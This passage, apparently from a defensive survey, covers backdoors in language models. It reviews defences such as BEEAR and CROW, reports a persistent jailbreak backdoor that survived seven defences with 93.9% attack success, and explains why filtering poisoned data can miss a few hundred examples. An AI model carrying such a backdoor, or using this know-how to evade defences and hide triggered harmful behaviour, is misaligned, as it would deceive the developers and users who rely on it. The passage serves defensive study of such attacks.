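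*Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes two similar methods. BEEAR uses the fact that a trigger shifts a model's internal representations in a fairly consistent direction, and trains the model to stay safe when they shift that way. CROW, from 2025, trains the model to keep its activations consistent from layer to layer, because triggers tend to disrupt that consistency.

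The same paper reports that five older backdoors either worked poorly or did not survive its tests. One defence reduced an older attack's success rate from 97.1% to 14.4%. The sleeper-agent backdoors also failed against either renewed safety training or a more advanced defence. This need not contradict Hubinger and colleagues, since a backdoor that survives safety training can still fail against a specialised method.

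But the researchers' new backdoor got past all seven defences they tried, including pruning, further safety training and BEAT. Its average attack success rate was 93.9% across eight models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. Owners could therefore miss it even if they both clean the model and check its inputs.

Antipov (2026), in *Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован*, a November article for the Russian site SecurityLab, describes three newer methods:

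- The first cleans a fine-tuning add-on by finding the directions in its weights that carry the backdoor and removing them. It reduced attack success from nearly 100% to less than 10% without any retraining.
- The second acts during fine-tuning. It adds several specialised blocks to the model and steers any backdoor into one of them, which the developer switches off before using the model. In most tests on four families of models, attack success fell from 100% to between 0% and 10%.
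- The third is for people who know neither the trigger nor the attacker's aim, and have no clean copy of the model. They plant different backdoors in several copies and look for components that all of these backdoors affect. They suppress those components, then briefly train the model on ordinary tasks to restore its quality.

The second method cannot help someone who downloads a finished model. The third suits that person best, but it depends on the attacker's backdoor sharing components with the backdoors the defender planted, which may not always be the case. In the poisoned retriever described earlier, training that completely removed a planted backdoor left the original one in place.

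A defender also has to find the components that control the backdoor, which are not always the ones that respond to the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied a backdoor that makes a model switch to another language. It used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into many separate features, and found features that identified triggered prompts almost perfectly. Switching off many of these features rarely stopped the change of language. Switching off some features in the residual stream, the main channel that carries information between layers, did suppress the backdoor.

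A cleaned model may therefore still recognise the trigger. To measure this, *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* trains its poisoned agents to write a particular phrase when they recognise the trigger, before they take the harmful action. If an agent still writes the phrase after cleaning but no longer takes the action, the defender has blocked the action without removing the recognition. The attack success rate alone would not show that the recognition remains.

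### Why checking the training data may not be enough

Developers who fine-tune a language model can try to keep poisoned examples out of their data. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite Souly and colleagues, who found that the number of poisoned examples needed to plant a backdoor stayed nearly constant as models grew. If 500 examples are enough, they make up only 0.001% of a dataset of 50 million, and a filter may miss them.

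A developer might also test a suspicious batch of data by training a small model on it and looking for bad behaviour. A clean result would not prove the batch safe, because it might have a different effect on a larger model or when mixed with other data. The developer should therefore also check the final model, trained on the full mixture.
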